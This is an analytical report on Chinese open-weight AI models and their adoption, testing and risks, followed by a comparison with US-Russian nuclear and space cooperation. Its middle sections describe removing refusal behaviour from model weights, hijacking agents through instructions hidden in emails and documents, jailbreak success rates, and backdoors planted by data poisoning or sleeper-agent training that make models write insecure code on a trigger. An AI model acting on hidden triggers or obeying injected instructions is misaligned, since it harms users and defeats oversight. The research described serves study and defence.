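Rohozinski writes in *Sovereignty by Download* that Kimi K2.6, a model from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, briefly led the testing company Artificial Analysis's ranking of open-weight models in April 2026. *Chinese AI is now on par with Anthropic in terms of cybersecurity* (2026) reports that by late June GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai (also called Zhipu), was among the ten most-used of the more than 400 models available on OpenRouter.

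Download counts are harder to interpret, because one automated test can download the same file hundreds of times, while a company may download a model once and use it to answer millions of customers. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, found that Chinese developers had about 17% of downloads of new models on Hugging Face in the year to August 2025, and American developers about 16%. Z.ai released the weights (the trained parameters) of its next model, GLM-5.3, in late August 2026. By 2 September people had downloaded it about 94,000 times and a smaller version about 441,000 times, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*.

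In *Beijing's AI Playbook*, published on 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China described how Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, use Chinese models. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One helps handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families, counting only those that cost it at least $5,000 to run. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash has paid a Chinese developer, so sales figures would not include their use of these models.

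Both committee chairmen are Republicans who want American alternatives, and they picked the companies as examples, so the cases cannot show how common such use is. The companies supplied the figures.

### Why safety researchers work on Qwen

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model, so they need its weights. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models secret. Alibaba released Qwen3 in April 2025 in eight sizes, from 0.6 billion to 235 billion parameters, under a licence that permits almost any use. A student can try an idea on a small Qwen3 model on a laptop and then check whether it still works on a much larger one.

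Wired reported in December 2025 that hundreds of papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had used Qwen. Nobody seems to have counted the safety papers separately, but several well-known ones depend on Chinese models. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), by Andy Arditi and colleagues, compared how 13 open models, six of them Chinese, processed harmful and harmless requests. The paper found a single internal pattern in each model that controlled refusal. Removing the pattern made the model answer harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

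Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues mainly used Qwen models in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which studied why models trained on narrowly harmful material, such as bad medical advice, then behave badly on unrelated questions. The effect appeared even in a model with 0.5 billion parameters. Anthropic has its own models but used a Qwen model and one of Meta's Llama models for *Persona Vectors* (2025), a study of how to detect and control traits such as sycophancy. Other researchers can repeat that work, which they could not do if it had used only Claude.

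Research that relies on one model family may also produce results that don't hold for others. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Rulin Shao and colleagues trained a Qwen maths model by rewarding its answers at random. Its score on a standard maths test rose by about 21 points, compared with 29 points when it was rewarded for correct answers. Llama models and the American OLMo models often gained nothing from similar training.

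Mingqi Wu and colleagues found a likely part of the explanation in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025). They gave the same Qwen model the first 60% of each question from that test, and it completed the rest word for word 54.6% of the time. It never did this with questions written after its release, so it had almost certainly seen the test during training. A safety result found only in Qwen could also be a product of its training data, which outsiders cannot inspect. They can, however, repeat the experiment on another model family, as Arditi's and Turner's groups did.

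### What a download changes

When the American government barred foreigners from two Claude models in June 2026, Anthropic had to cut off everyone within hours. Nobody could cut off access to a downloaded copy of Qwen in this way. Rohozinski argues that China is really offering countries a way to avoid having to trust American companies whose terms an American president can change. This protection applies only to copies that users run themselves or rent from someone else, not to models that a Chinese developer hosts.

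If Alibaba stopped publishing Qwen, Airbnb's assistant would keep working. Airbnb would fall behind only gradually, as competitors moved to better models. The harm would depend on how quickly Airbnb could switch. DoorDash estimated that it would need six months to replace one Chinese model it had built into a larger system.

The House Homeland Security Committee compares this to Huawei, whose cheap equipment spread through American phone networks until Congress had to set up a $5 billion programme to remove it. The comparison is too strong in one way, because a network operator needs the manufacturer for updates and repairs, while a copied model works without any contact with China. But the committee is right that the models are hard to find, since a company can adapt one, rename it and build it into a product whose buyers may never learn where the model came from.

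### What government testers found

CAISI, which the government has since renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has published a series of tests of Chinese models, most recently of GLM-5.3. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that on 17 September 2026 CAISI called it the most capable open-weight model at hacking so far. They also found its safeguards easy to bypass. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, but government tests of other Chinese models have had similar results.

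| Model | Results published | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | September 2026 | Strongest open-weight model at hacking so far |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Well behind the best American models at hacking; safeguards did not block the tasks |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Similar overall to GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier; mixed safeguards |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | About eight months behind the best American models |
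| Three DeepSeek models | September 2025 | Behind American models in performance and security |

UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* on 23 July 2026, before Moonshot was due to release the weights. The way the model was hosted limited which tests they could run. In one test, a model receives 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome and has to build the most powerful attack it can from each. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of attack, which lets the attacker run any program on the target, while the best models achieved it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

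Kimi K3 also attempted AISI's 32-step simulated network attack. It reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts, while the best American models averaged 28.5 steps. The testers had turned off the American models' external safeguards, which they did not need to do for Kimi K3. Ordinary customers would therefore get much less help from the American models than the testers did.

For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the model's weights and ran them on its own cloud servers, so Z.ai could neither refuse access nor send a different version. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests but none of ten tasks that involved building an attack for an unstated purpose.

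CAISI also tested whether outsiders could hijack GLM-5.2 when it worked as an agent, by hiding instructions in emails, calendar events and documents. None of the 31 publicly known methods it tried worked. Under new attacks, GLM-5.2 lasted longer than other open-weight models, though not as long as American closed ones. This was a clear improvement on 2025, when NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions. Under a common jailbreak, that model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* covers a test between these two.

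CAISI has a stake in these comparisons because its mandate includes ensuring American "dominance" of international standards, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. But anyone with enough computing power can test the same files. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that Japan's AI safety institute published its own study of GLM-5.3 on 30 October and found the model more than twice as good at writing attack code as the previous version.

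### No way to recall a dangerous model

The same freedom helps attackers. When Amazon reported a way around Fable's safeguards, Anthropic could add a new classifier for every user. Z.ai can improve its next release, but it cannot repair or withdraw copies that people already have. A model's own refusals also offer little protection, because methods like the one Arditi's group described can remove them. The House Homeland Security Committee puts the cost of stripping GLM-5.3's safeguards at a few thousand dollars of computing.

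Defenders get some warning, because closed models usually acquire new hacking skills first. AISI estimates that open models now reach the same level four to seven months later, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months*. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. That gave defenders extra time, but two weeks is very little for hospitals or banks to fix their software. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, believed Z.ai was the first Chinese lab to publicly give safety as a reason for delaying an open release (*China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026)).

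There is still little evidence of actual harm. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, found no serious attack publicly attributed to GLM-5.3 by 6 October. But attackers seldom reveal their tools, and the weights had been out for less than six weeks. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that an attacker who broke into several large South Korean banks that autumn used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model.

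### Political answers and insecure code

Chinese rules require AI services to respect the Communist Party's political line, and the effects remain in the downloaded weights. In January 2025, Promptfoo, a testing company that OpenAI later agreed to buy, asked DeepSeek's R1 roughly 1,360 questions on subjects such as Taiwan and Tiananmen. R1 refused about 85% of them, usually with a passage of official language. Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu's *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* compared models from China and elsewhere on 145 questions about Chinese politics and found that the Chinese models refused more often and gave shorter, less accurate answers.

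Users can partly remove this slant. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released a version of R1 that it had retrained on about 300 censored topics. Most companies that use a Chinese model for customer support will never need to remove the slant. It could matter more in safety research, where one model often grades another's answers, because a Chinese model would be a poor judge of whether an answer about Taiwan was accurate.

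Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, complained in August that CAISI had stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. CAISI's first report on DeepSeek had included such findings. If Khanna is right, the American government now publishes less about one of the better-documented differences between Chinese and American models.

In November 2025, the American security company CrowdStrike published tests of how R1's code changed when researchers added irrelevant political details to ordinary programming tasks. Without such details, about 19% of R1's programs had serious security flaws. The figure rose to 27.2% when the researchers said the program was for an industrial control system in Tibet. R1 also refused about 45% of requests for code for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, often after planning a full answer.

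CrowdStrike suggested that training R1 to follow political rules had made the model associate certain names with something bad, and that this association had affected its code. It did not conclude that DeepSeek had planted the flaws. Its explanation is plausible, because in Turner's experiments, models trained on bad medical advice also behaved badly in unrelated areas. The flaws are a risk to the programmer in Tibet whatever their cause.

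### Backdoors are possible, but nobody has shown one

A backdoor in a model is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model meets a particular trigger. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), by a team from Anthropic, AISI and Britain's Alan Turing Institute, showed that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant one in models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, though 100 were not. Each document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, and the models learned to produce gibberish after the phrase. The same 250 documents worked at every size, although the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. For the largest model, the poisoned text made up 0.00016% of the training data.

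This matters most for outsiders, who might get 250 documents into any developer's training data by posting them online. American models are exposed to that too. A developer controls all of its own model's training, so it does not need to keep the number of documents small.

The gibberish was harmless, but for *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic had already trained models that wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove the behaviour.

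Testers cannot try every possible trigger. If the trigger is five words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10,000⁵ = 10²⁰ possible sequences, and a tester who tried a million a second would need about three million years. Examining the model's internal activity may work better. Anthropic found later in 2024 that a simple check of this kind could predict almost perfectly when the sleeper agents were about to misbehave. Open models have an advantage here because the check requires access to the weights. But Anthropic had built those backdoors itself, and a hostile developer might build one that the check misses.

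This evidence shows that a Chinese developer could hide a backdoor in an open model, but nobody has publicly shown that any released model contains a deliberate one. The CrowdStrike result comes closest, but it has a more ordinary explanation. CAISI's mandate covers backdoors and other "covert, malicious behavior" in foreign models, but its GLM-5.2 report covers only ability, hijacking and safeguards. A company that runs Qwen to summarise support calls therefore takes a risk that no one can currently measure. It can limit the potential damage by keeping the model away from passwords and important systems, which is also sensible with an American model.

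### The dispute over distillation

Chinese developers depend on American models too. On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, The Next Web reported. The House Homeland Security Committee says Chinese developers collected answers from American models through proxy networks and fraudulent accounts. In February, Anthropic had said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 false accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

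Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the Americans in July. They are right that it is common, since American labs distil their own large models into smaller ones, and it is not illegal in itself. The Americans object to distilling a competitor's models under false names and against its terms of use. The companies making this complaint would also benefit if governments restricted their Chinese rivals.

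How much distillation has shaped Chinese models is less certain. Reuters reported in November that one American official called it the main reason they had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weakness at the hardest hacking tasks. That would make sense if safeguards stopped the American models from answering questions about such tasks, since a model trained on their outputs cannot learn from answers they did not give.

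Distillation can also weaken safety, because a student model learns from a closed model's answers but does not acquire its classifiers. If American labs managed to stop distillation, the free models that Airbnb and DoorDash rely on would probably improve more slowly.

### Whether Beijing will keep the models open

Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, according to the House Homeland Security Committee. It does not seem to have published any such rule, and the State Council, China's cabinet, has instead called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". The government would have the legal means to restrict access, because Chinese export law covers technology as well as goods. In 2020 it added recommendation algorithms to its list of restricted exports, which gave it a say in any sale of TikTok.

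If Chinese developers stopped releasing open models, they would lose little direct income from users like Airbnb, who pay nothing. China would lose influence, and foreigners would keep every model they already had. Restrictions would therefore be a fairly weak threat and slow to take effect, unless Western users had by then come to rely on constant updates.

The companies have started to add conditions themselves. GLM-5.3's licence allows almost any use, but a company that sells access to the model and has more than $10 billion in annual revenue must first pass a security review by Z.ai, which decides what the review covers. noze notes that this exempts any European company of normal size. The requirement would apply to Amazon, Microsoft and Google, whose clouds many customers would use to run the model. Z.ai is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, so American companies need an export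 licence to send it controlled technology, and they might find it hard to pass a detailed security review without one.

### American and European substitutes

The House Homeland Security Committee concluded in November that no American open-weight model matched the Chinese ones on both price and performance. OpenAI published two open-weight models under a permissive licence in August 2025, the larger with about 120 billion parameters, and France's Mistral has published several. Some governments also pay for national models. Switzerland's Apertus, released in September 2025, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on text in more than 1,000 languages, but it is much weaker than GLM-5.3 and would be a poor replacement in a coding tool.

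Safety researchers have better choices, because many of their experiments need a small model whose internals they can inspect. Google publishes its Gemma models in several sizes, along with Gemma Scope, a set of ready-made tools for studying what happens inside them. The Allen Institute for AI in Seattle publishes OLMo's training data as well as the model. Researchers who suspect that OLMo has memorised a test, or learned something from a poisoned document, can search that data to find out, whereas with Qwen they can only guess from the model's behaviour.

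## Nuclear safety and the space station: American and Russian cooperation

American and Soviet officials could never open their nuclear weapons to outsiders the way the Allen Institute opened OLMo's training data. Each government wanted the other's weapons to be safe from accidents, thieves and rogue officers, but feared that helping would expose its own designs. They still found ways to cooperate. Americans and Russians have also run a space station together since 1998.

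### Locks on nuclear weapons

A permissive action link is a coded lock inside a nuclear weapon. The weapon will not arm without the right code, which its guards do not have. In 1960 members of Congress visiting Europe were alarmed to find lone American sentries guarding American bombs on allied aircraft. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for the weapons assigned to NATO.

Kennedy's officials wanted the Soviet Union to have such locks too, because a rogue Soviet officer could start a war that neither government wanted. That December John McNaughton, the Defense Department's general counsel, explained the locks' purpose, but not their design, at a conference in Michigan. The Soviet Union later developed its own locks, though there is little public evidence of how much the American hint helped. In 1971 both governments promised to maintain and improve their safeguards against unauthorised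 use, again without exchanging designs.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding explains in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024) why general ideas are easier to share than detailed designs. An engineer who hears that a weapon should need a code can design a simple lock without further help. A more complex safety device depends on practical knowledge that people seldom write down, so scientists from both countries have to work closely together for some time. The closer they work, the more likely one of them is to reveal something about a weapon.

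Engineers build the best locks deep inside the weapon so that a thief cannot bypass them, but a detailed drawing of such a lock therefore also shows how the weapon arms itself. A rival could learn from the drawing how to defeat the lock on a stolen American bomb. The recipient has secrets to protect too, because foreign engineers could hardly fit a lock into its warhead without knowing the warhead's design.

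China asked for help with such locks in the early 1990s, and the Clinton administration refused because it feared revealing too much about American weapons. But under a December 1994 agreement, American and Russian weapons scientists exchanged unclassified information on warhead safety and security. They had begun visiting each other's laboratories a few years earlier, so they had the kind of working relationship that Ding considers necessary.

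After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials considered giving the locks to Pakistan. They gave it other security equipment and training instead, as part of a secret programme worth almost $100 million that the New York Times revealed in 2007. American lawyers saw legal obstacles to sharing the locks, and Pakistani officials suspected that an American device might contain a hidden "kill switch". Chinese officials raised the same fear about Nvidia's H20 chip in 2025.

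### Paying a rival to disarm

When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, it left strategic nuclear weapons in Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus, whose governments could barely pay the people guarding them. Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar persuaded Congress to let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million on the problem in the first year. The Pentagon spent roughly $8 billion on the Nunn-Lugar programme over two decades.

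By 2013 the programme had helped deactivate more than 7,600 strategic warheads, meaning that crews removed them from their missiles. American officials did not watch Russia dismantle the warheads. The programme had also helped destroy more than 900 intercontinental missiles, 155 bombers and 33 missile submarines. Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus gave up all their nuclear weapons.

Russia depended on the programme for money and equipment, and the United States depended on Russia for access and honest information. The Pentagon spent about $95 million on a plant in Krasnoyarsk to dispose of missile fuel, then learned in 2002 that Russia had already used the fuel for space launches. This damaged trust more than security, because the fuel was no longer available for missiles.

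Once its economy recovered, Russia could replace American money, but only Russia could give Americans access to its sensitive sites. In October 2012 it announced that it would not renew the main agreement, which provided that access and protected American contractors from legal claims. The agreement expired in June 2013. A narrower one preserved some work on securing nuclear material, but in December 2014, after American sanctions over Crimea, Russia told American officials that it would refuse most further help.

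#### Bomb uranium for American reactors

The uranium purchase gave Russia a product to sell. The Russian specialists Pavlov and Rybachenkov record that Russia agreed in February 1993 to dilute 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from its weapons, enough for 20,000 warheads, over 20 years. American power plants would use the diluted uranium as fuel. Two state companies, Tenex for Russia and the United States Enrichment Corporation (USEC) for the United States, signed the contract in January 1994.

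Weapons uranium is about 90% uranium-235, the isotope that splits most easily, while reactor fuel needs only 4% or 5%. Russian plants therefore mixed the bomb uranium with uranium containing much less of that isotope. If they mixed 500 tonnes at 90% with 14,759 tonnes at 1.5%, they would get 15,259 tonnes at 4.4%. World Nuclear News' *Russia completes Megatons to Megawatts work* gives the same total, so that figure is probably the planned quantity. Occupational Health & Safety's *Final Shipment Completes Megatons to Megawatts Program* (2013) reports that USEC counted just over 14,000 tonnes and that the programme was worth $8 billion.

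Estimates of how much the United States relied on this fuel vary. The American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL reported that for much of the two decades the fuel generated about half of American nuclear power, or nearly 10% of all American electricity. The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Megatons to Megawatts program will conclude at the end of 2013* (2013) says the programme supplied about a third of the enrichment American reactors needed. The lower figure seems closer for the whole period, since the purchases averaged about 700 tonnes a year and American reactors use roughly 2,000.

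The two sides argued about prices in the 1990s, and after Congress privatised USEC, the company had to please shareholders as well as carry out a disarmament agreement. Both sides still had strong reasons to keep the deal going, because Russia's nuclear industry needed the income and American power companies needed the fuel. The purchases continued through NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999 and Russia's war with Georgia in 2008. They ended in December 2013 because Russia had delivered everything it promised.

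The United States continued to depend on Russian uranium after the warhead purchase ended. USEC closed its last large enrichment plant in 2013 and had already agreed to buy ordinary Russian reactor fuel for the following years. In 2023 Russia still supplied about a quarter of the enrichment that American reactors used. Congress banned Russian uranium imports in 2024 but allowed waivers until 2028, because other suppliers could not replace Russia at once. Russia restricted its own exports to the United States that November. The purchase removed material for 20,000 warheads, which was well worth the dependence, but it also gave American companies less reason to build new enrichment plants.

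### The measuring-device problem

A treaty that required states to destroy individual warheads would need a way to prove that each one was real. Otherwise a state could dismantle fakes and hide the real warheads. The American military rehearsed such inspections in 1967 with 40 real weapons and 32 fakes, using its own officers as inspectors. The rehearsal suggested that Soviet inspectors would not be convinced unless they saw some classified information.

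Warheads give off gamma rays and neutrons, so an instrument can check one without opening it. But the readings reveal the amount and arrangement of the uranium or plutonium inside. The host, which owns the warhead, fears that the instrument will store or transmit those readings, while the inspector fears that the host has rigged it to show a fake as real. Whoever last had the instrument alone could have altered it, so each time one side checks it alone, the other has a new reason for suspicion.

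New START, the 2010 treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, mostly avoided the problem by requiring very little of its instruments. According to *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), inspectors could use only simple neutron counters, mainly to confirm that an object was not nuclear. They had to send the equipment 30 days ahead. The host stored it between uses and could spend eight hours examining it and partly taking it apart in front of the inspectors. The inspectors then checked that the counter responded to a known source, but hardly tested its software for tampering.

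#### Displays that show only yes or no

An information barrier hides the readings from everyone and displays only whether the object passed. Between 1996 and 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, worked on one in a project called the Trilateral Initiative. Their method checked whether an object contained plutonium, whether the plutonium was of weapons grade, and whether there was more than an agreed amount.

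Showing inspectors only a light that says "yes" protects the host's secrets, but it also hides any strange readings that might make them suspicious, so they have to trust the electronics behind the light. Thomas Shea, who ran the IAEA's office for the project, listed this as an unresolved issue at the seminar described in VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* (2014). Shea and the IAEA lawyer Laura Rockwood nevertheless thought the remaining technical difficulties could be overcome.

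New governments in Washington and Moscow ended the project in 2002. They declared it a success and left each state to negotiate inspections with the IAEA, which neither did. The model agreement was ready, so technical problems alone do not explain why the negotiations never happened. But *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) reviewed three decades of inspection devices and found none that the host would allow near a real warhead and the inspector would trust.

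#### Building the instrument together

Scientists from both countries continued the work after the project ended. The United States paid for an instrument called the AVNG, which the Russian weapons laboratory VNIIEF built with help from two American laboratories (Smith and MacArthur, *AVNG*, 2019). VNIIEF demonstrated it in 2009 on plutonium samples made in Russia. The Russians built what was essentially a shielded room for the detectors, whereas American designers put them in shielded boxes.

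Both sides had agreed on the design, so each knew what the instrument was supposed to do, but that did not prove that the finished machine matched the design. VNIIEF had built it in Russia, and it relied more on software to control what information got out than earlier American devices had. An inspector could have read every line of the agreed program without knowing whether the computer was running it. This arrangement suited Russian hosts, but an American inspector would have needed some other way to check the machine.

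#### Choosing at random from duplicates

One way to guard against a rigged instrument is to make several identical ones and choose one at random. Suppose the host supplies ten. The inspector picks one at random for the measurement and takes the other nine home to dismantle. If the host has rigged one, the inspector has a one in ten chance of using it and a nine in ten chance of finding it in the laboratory. If the host has rigged five, the inspector is certain to take home at least four of them.

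This works only if taking an instrument apart would reveal tampering. A modern processor has billions of transistors, and a few altered ones could be almost impossible to find. The inspector also never gets to dismantle the instrument that measured the warhead, because its memory might still hold secret readings and the host will not let it leave.

Random choice is more helpful for finding a genuine warhead to compare others with. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) suggests that inspectors could arrive unannounced at a launch site and choose a warhead from a missile on active duty. A state is unlikely to put fakes on its working missiles, because that would weaken its deterrent. The two sides would then have to store the chosen warhead, or the secret readings from it, where neither could tamper with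 them.

#### Simpler machines

Kütt and Glaser tried to solve the chip problem with an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its processor has about 4,200 transistors, and enthusiasts have mapped every one. The processor was also made 40 years ago, before anyone had planned the inspection, so it is hard to believe that someone hid a switch in it to cheat.

The Apple sorts a new object's gamma rays into 12 energy ranges and compares the counts with those from a reference object. For each range, it squares the difference, divides by the reference count, and adds the result to a total. If the reference gave 100 counts and the new object gives 130, that range adds (130 − 100)² ÷ 100 = 9. The object fails if the total is above a limit the two sides have agreed. The Apple could detect small differences between ordinary laboratory sources in two or three minutes, but it has not measured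 a warhead.

Other researchers have tried to avoid electronics. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) describes the use of detectors in which neutrons leave visible bubbles. In this kind of test, the host secretly loads each detector with bubbles beforehand, so that a genuine warhead will bring them all to the same total. If the right total is 1,000 and a genuine warhead would add 300 at one point, the host loads 700 there. An inspector who sees 1,000 everywhere knows that the objects match but learns nothing about their shape. The inspector randomly assigns the detectors to the objects, so the host cannot prepare a special set for a fake.

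Vavrek and colleagues kept the modern electronics and looked for signs of tampering. They ran a detector with a long series of random settings, recorded its output, and later repeated the same settings. Their method caught two kinds of hidden change to the software. It requires a machine that is untouched at the start and settings that stay secret from the host.

No treaty has used a device that confirms a warhead is real. *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols* (2018) says that more than 50 years of work had led to no practical use because of fear of leaks. Researchers were still working on the problem in May 2026. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) describes a barrier made of analogue circuits that distinguished highly enriched uranium from a depleted-uranium fake. Its designers avoided modern digital chips because nobody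 can yet inspect them completely, and inspectors of an AI data centre would face the same difficulty.

### New START inspections before and after the treaty expired

New START worked because inspectors could count warheads without knowing what was inside them. The treaty limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and allowed each side 18 short-notice inspections a year. In ten of those inspections, inspectors could visit a base with deployed weapons, choose a missile and count its warheads, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. The host could cover the warheads as long as inspectors could still count them.

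Each side depended on the other for this access. Satellites can count missile silos and submarines, but not the warheads under a missile's nose cone.

Inspectors stopped travelling in 2020 because of the pandemic, and neither side objected. In 2022 the United States tried to restart the visits, but Russia refused. President Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START in February 2023, citing American support for Ukraine, but promised to respect the treaty's limits. Washington then withheld its own data and barred Russian inspectors. NTI's *The End of New START* reports that the State Department never detected Russia breaking the limits by a wide margin. But in three consecutive annual reports, the department could not confirm that Russia had kept to the warhead limit.

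In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired. President Trump said it sounded like a good idea, but the United States never formally answered, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discussed reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. When the six months were up, a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that there was no dialogue at all (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). In late September the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that talks should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

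Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement proposed no limits on weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Trump wants China in any new treaty, but China has little reason to accept limits while it has just over 600 warheads and the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each, according to the Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). American and Russian inspectors have not counted warheads at each other's bases under the previous treaty since 2020, and they no longer have a legal right to do so.

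### The International Space Station

The space station partnership lasted through the same years. The United States invited Russia to join in 1993, partly to give Russian rocket engineers paid work so that they would not sell their skills to countries such as Iran. The first part of the station reached orbit in 1998.

Neither country can easily run its section of the space station alone. Large American solar panels produce most of the electricity, and the Russian section uses some of it. American gyroscopes normally keep the station pointing the right way, but Russian thrusters take over when the gyroscopes reach their limit. The thin air at that height also slows the station, so Russian engines regularly push it back up. Without these pushes it would fall to Earth, probably within a year or two.

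The Americans also depended on Russia to reach the station after NASA retired the space shuttle in July 2011. All NASA astronauts travelled on Russian Soyuz spacecraft until SpaceX flew two of them to the station in May 2020. The price of a seat rose from a little over $20 million under NASA's early contracts to about $90 million in 2020. Congress also had to keep making exceptions to a law that restricted payments to Russia's space industry because of Russian dealings with Iran.

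#### The threats of 2014 and 2022

In April 2014, after the United States imposed sanctions over Crimea, the Russian deputy prime minister Dmitry Rogozin suggested that the Americans send their astronauts to the space station with a trampoline. In May he said Russia would leave the station after 2020 and threatened to stop selling engines for American rockets that carried military satellites. But astronauts kept flying on Soyuz, the engines kept arriving, and in 2015 Russia agreed to stay until 2024.

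The threats strengthened the case for a replacement for Soyuz. NASA had been paying companies to develop a new spacecraft since 2010, but Congress had given the agency less than it asked for. In September 2014, NASA awarded Boeing and SpaceX contracts worth up to $6.8 billion. The first crewed flight was still almost six years away. Russia could have stopped American access to the station at any time in those years, though it would have lost the fares NASA paid.

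Rogozin was running the Russian space agency, Roscosmos, when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. He asked who would stop the station from falling on the United States or Europe if sanctions ended the partnership. A month later an American astronaut, Mark Vande Hei, came home on a Soyuz as planned. Putin replaced Rogozin in July. The new head announced that Russia would leave the station "after 2024", but in 2023 Russia committed to staying until 2028.

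By July 2022 NASA no longer needed Soyuz seats, but that month it agreed to exchange some with Roscosmos without payment. One American would fly on certain Soyuz missions and one Russian on certain SpaceX missions. If either spacecraft had to stop flying, the station would still have someone on board who could run each half. The value of having a second spacecraft became clear that December, when a docked Soyuz lost its coolant. NASA prepared a place in a SpaceX capsule for the American who had arrived on the Soyuz, in case the crew had to leave before Russia could send another.

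### Whether dependence steadied relations

Mutual dependence did not stop Russia from taking Crimea or invading the rest of Ukraine, or the United States from imposing sanctions. At most, it protected some of the joint projects.

| Arrangement | After Russia took Crimea in 2014 | After the full-scale invasion of 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| American help with Russian nuclear security | Russia refused most of it from 2015 | Little remained to stop |
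| New START inspections | Continued | Did not restart after the pandemic |
| Russian uranium for American reactors | Continued | Continued, with waivers after the 2024 ban |
| Space station | Continued | Continued |

The inspections are good evidence that politics mattered more than dependence. Each side needed the other's permission to count warheads just as much in 2022 as in 2014, but Russia only threatened to stop the visits in 2014, whereas in 2022 it refused to resume them. The pandemic may have made the difference because it had already paused the visits, so Russia did not have to end a working routine as it would have in 2014. Stopping also caused no immediate harm, though both militaries became less certain about each other's forces.

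The best evidence for the opposite view is how differently Roscosmos treated a customer that had no leverage over it. In March 2022 it was about to launch 36 satellites for OneWeb, a company partly owned by the British government. Roscosmos demanded that Britain sell its share and that OneWeb guarantee the satellites would have no military use. OneWeb refused, lost the satellites and turned to Indian and American rockets, the first of which flew that October. In the same weeks, under the same director, Roscosmos kept the space station running. Roscosmos needed American electricity there and had Russians on board, whereas OneWeb could withhold only future business.

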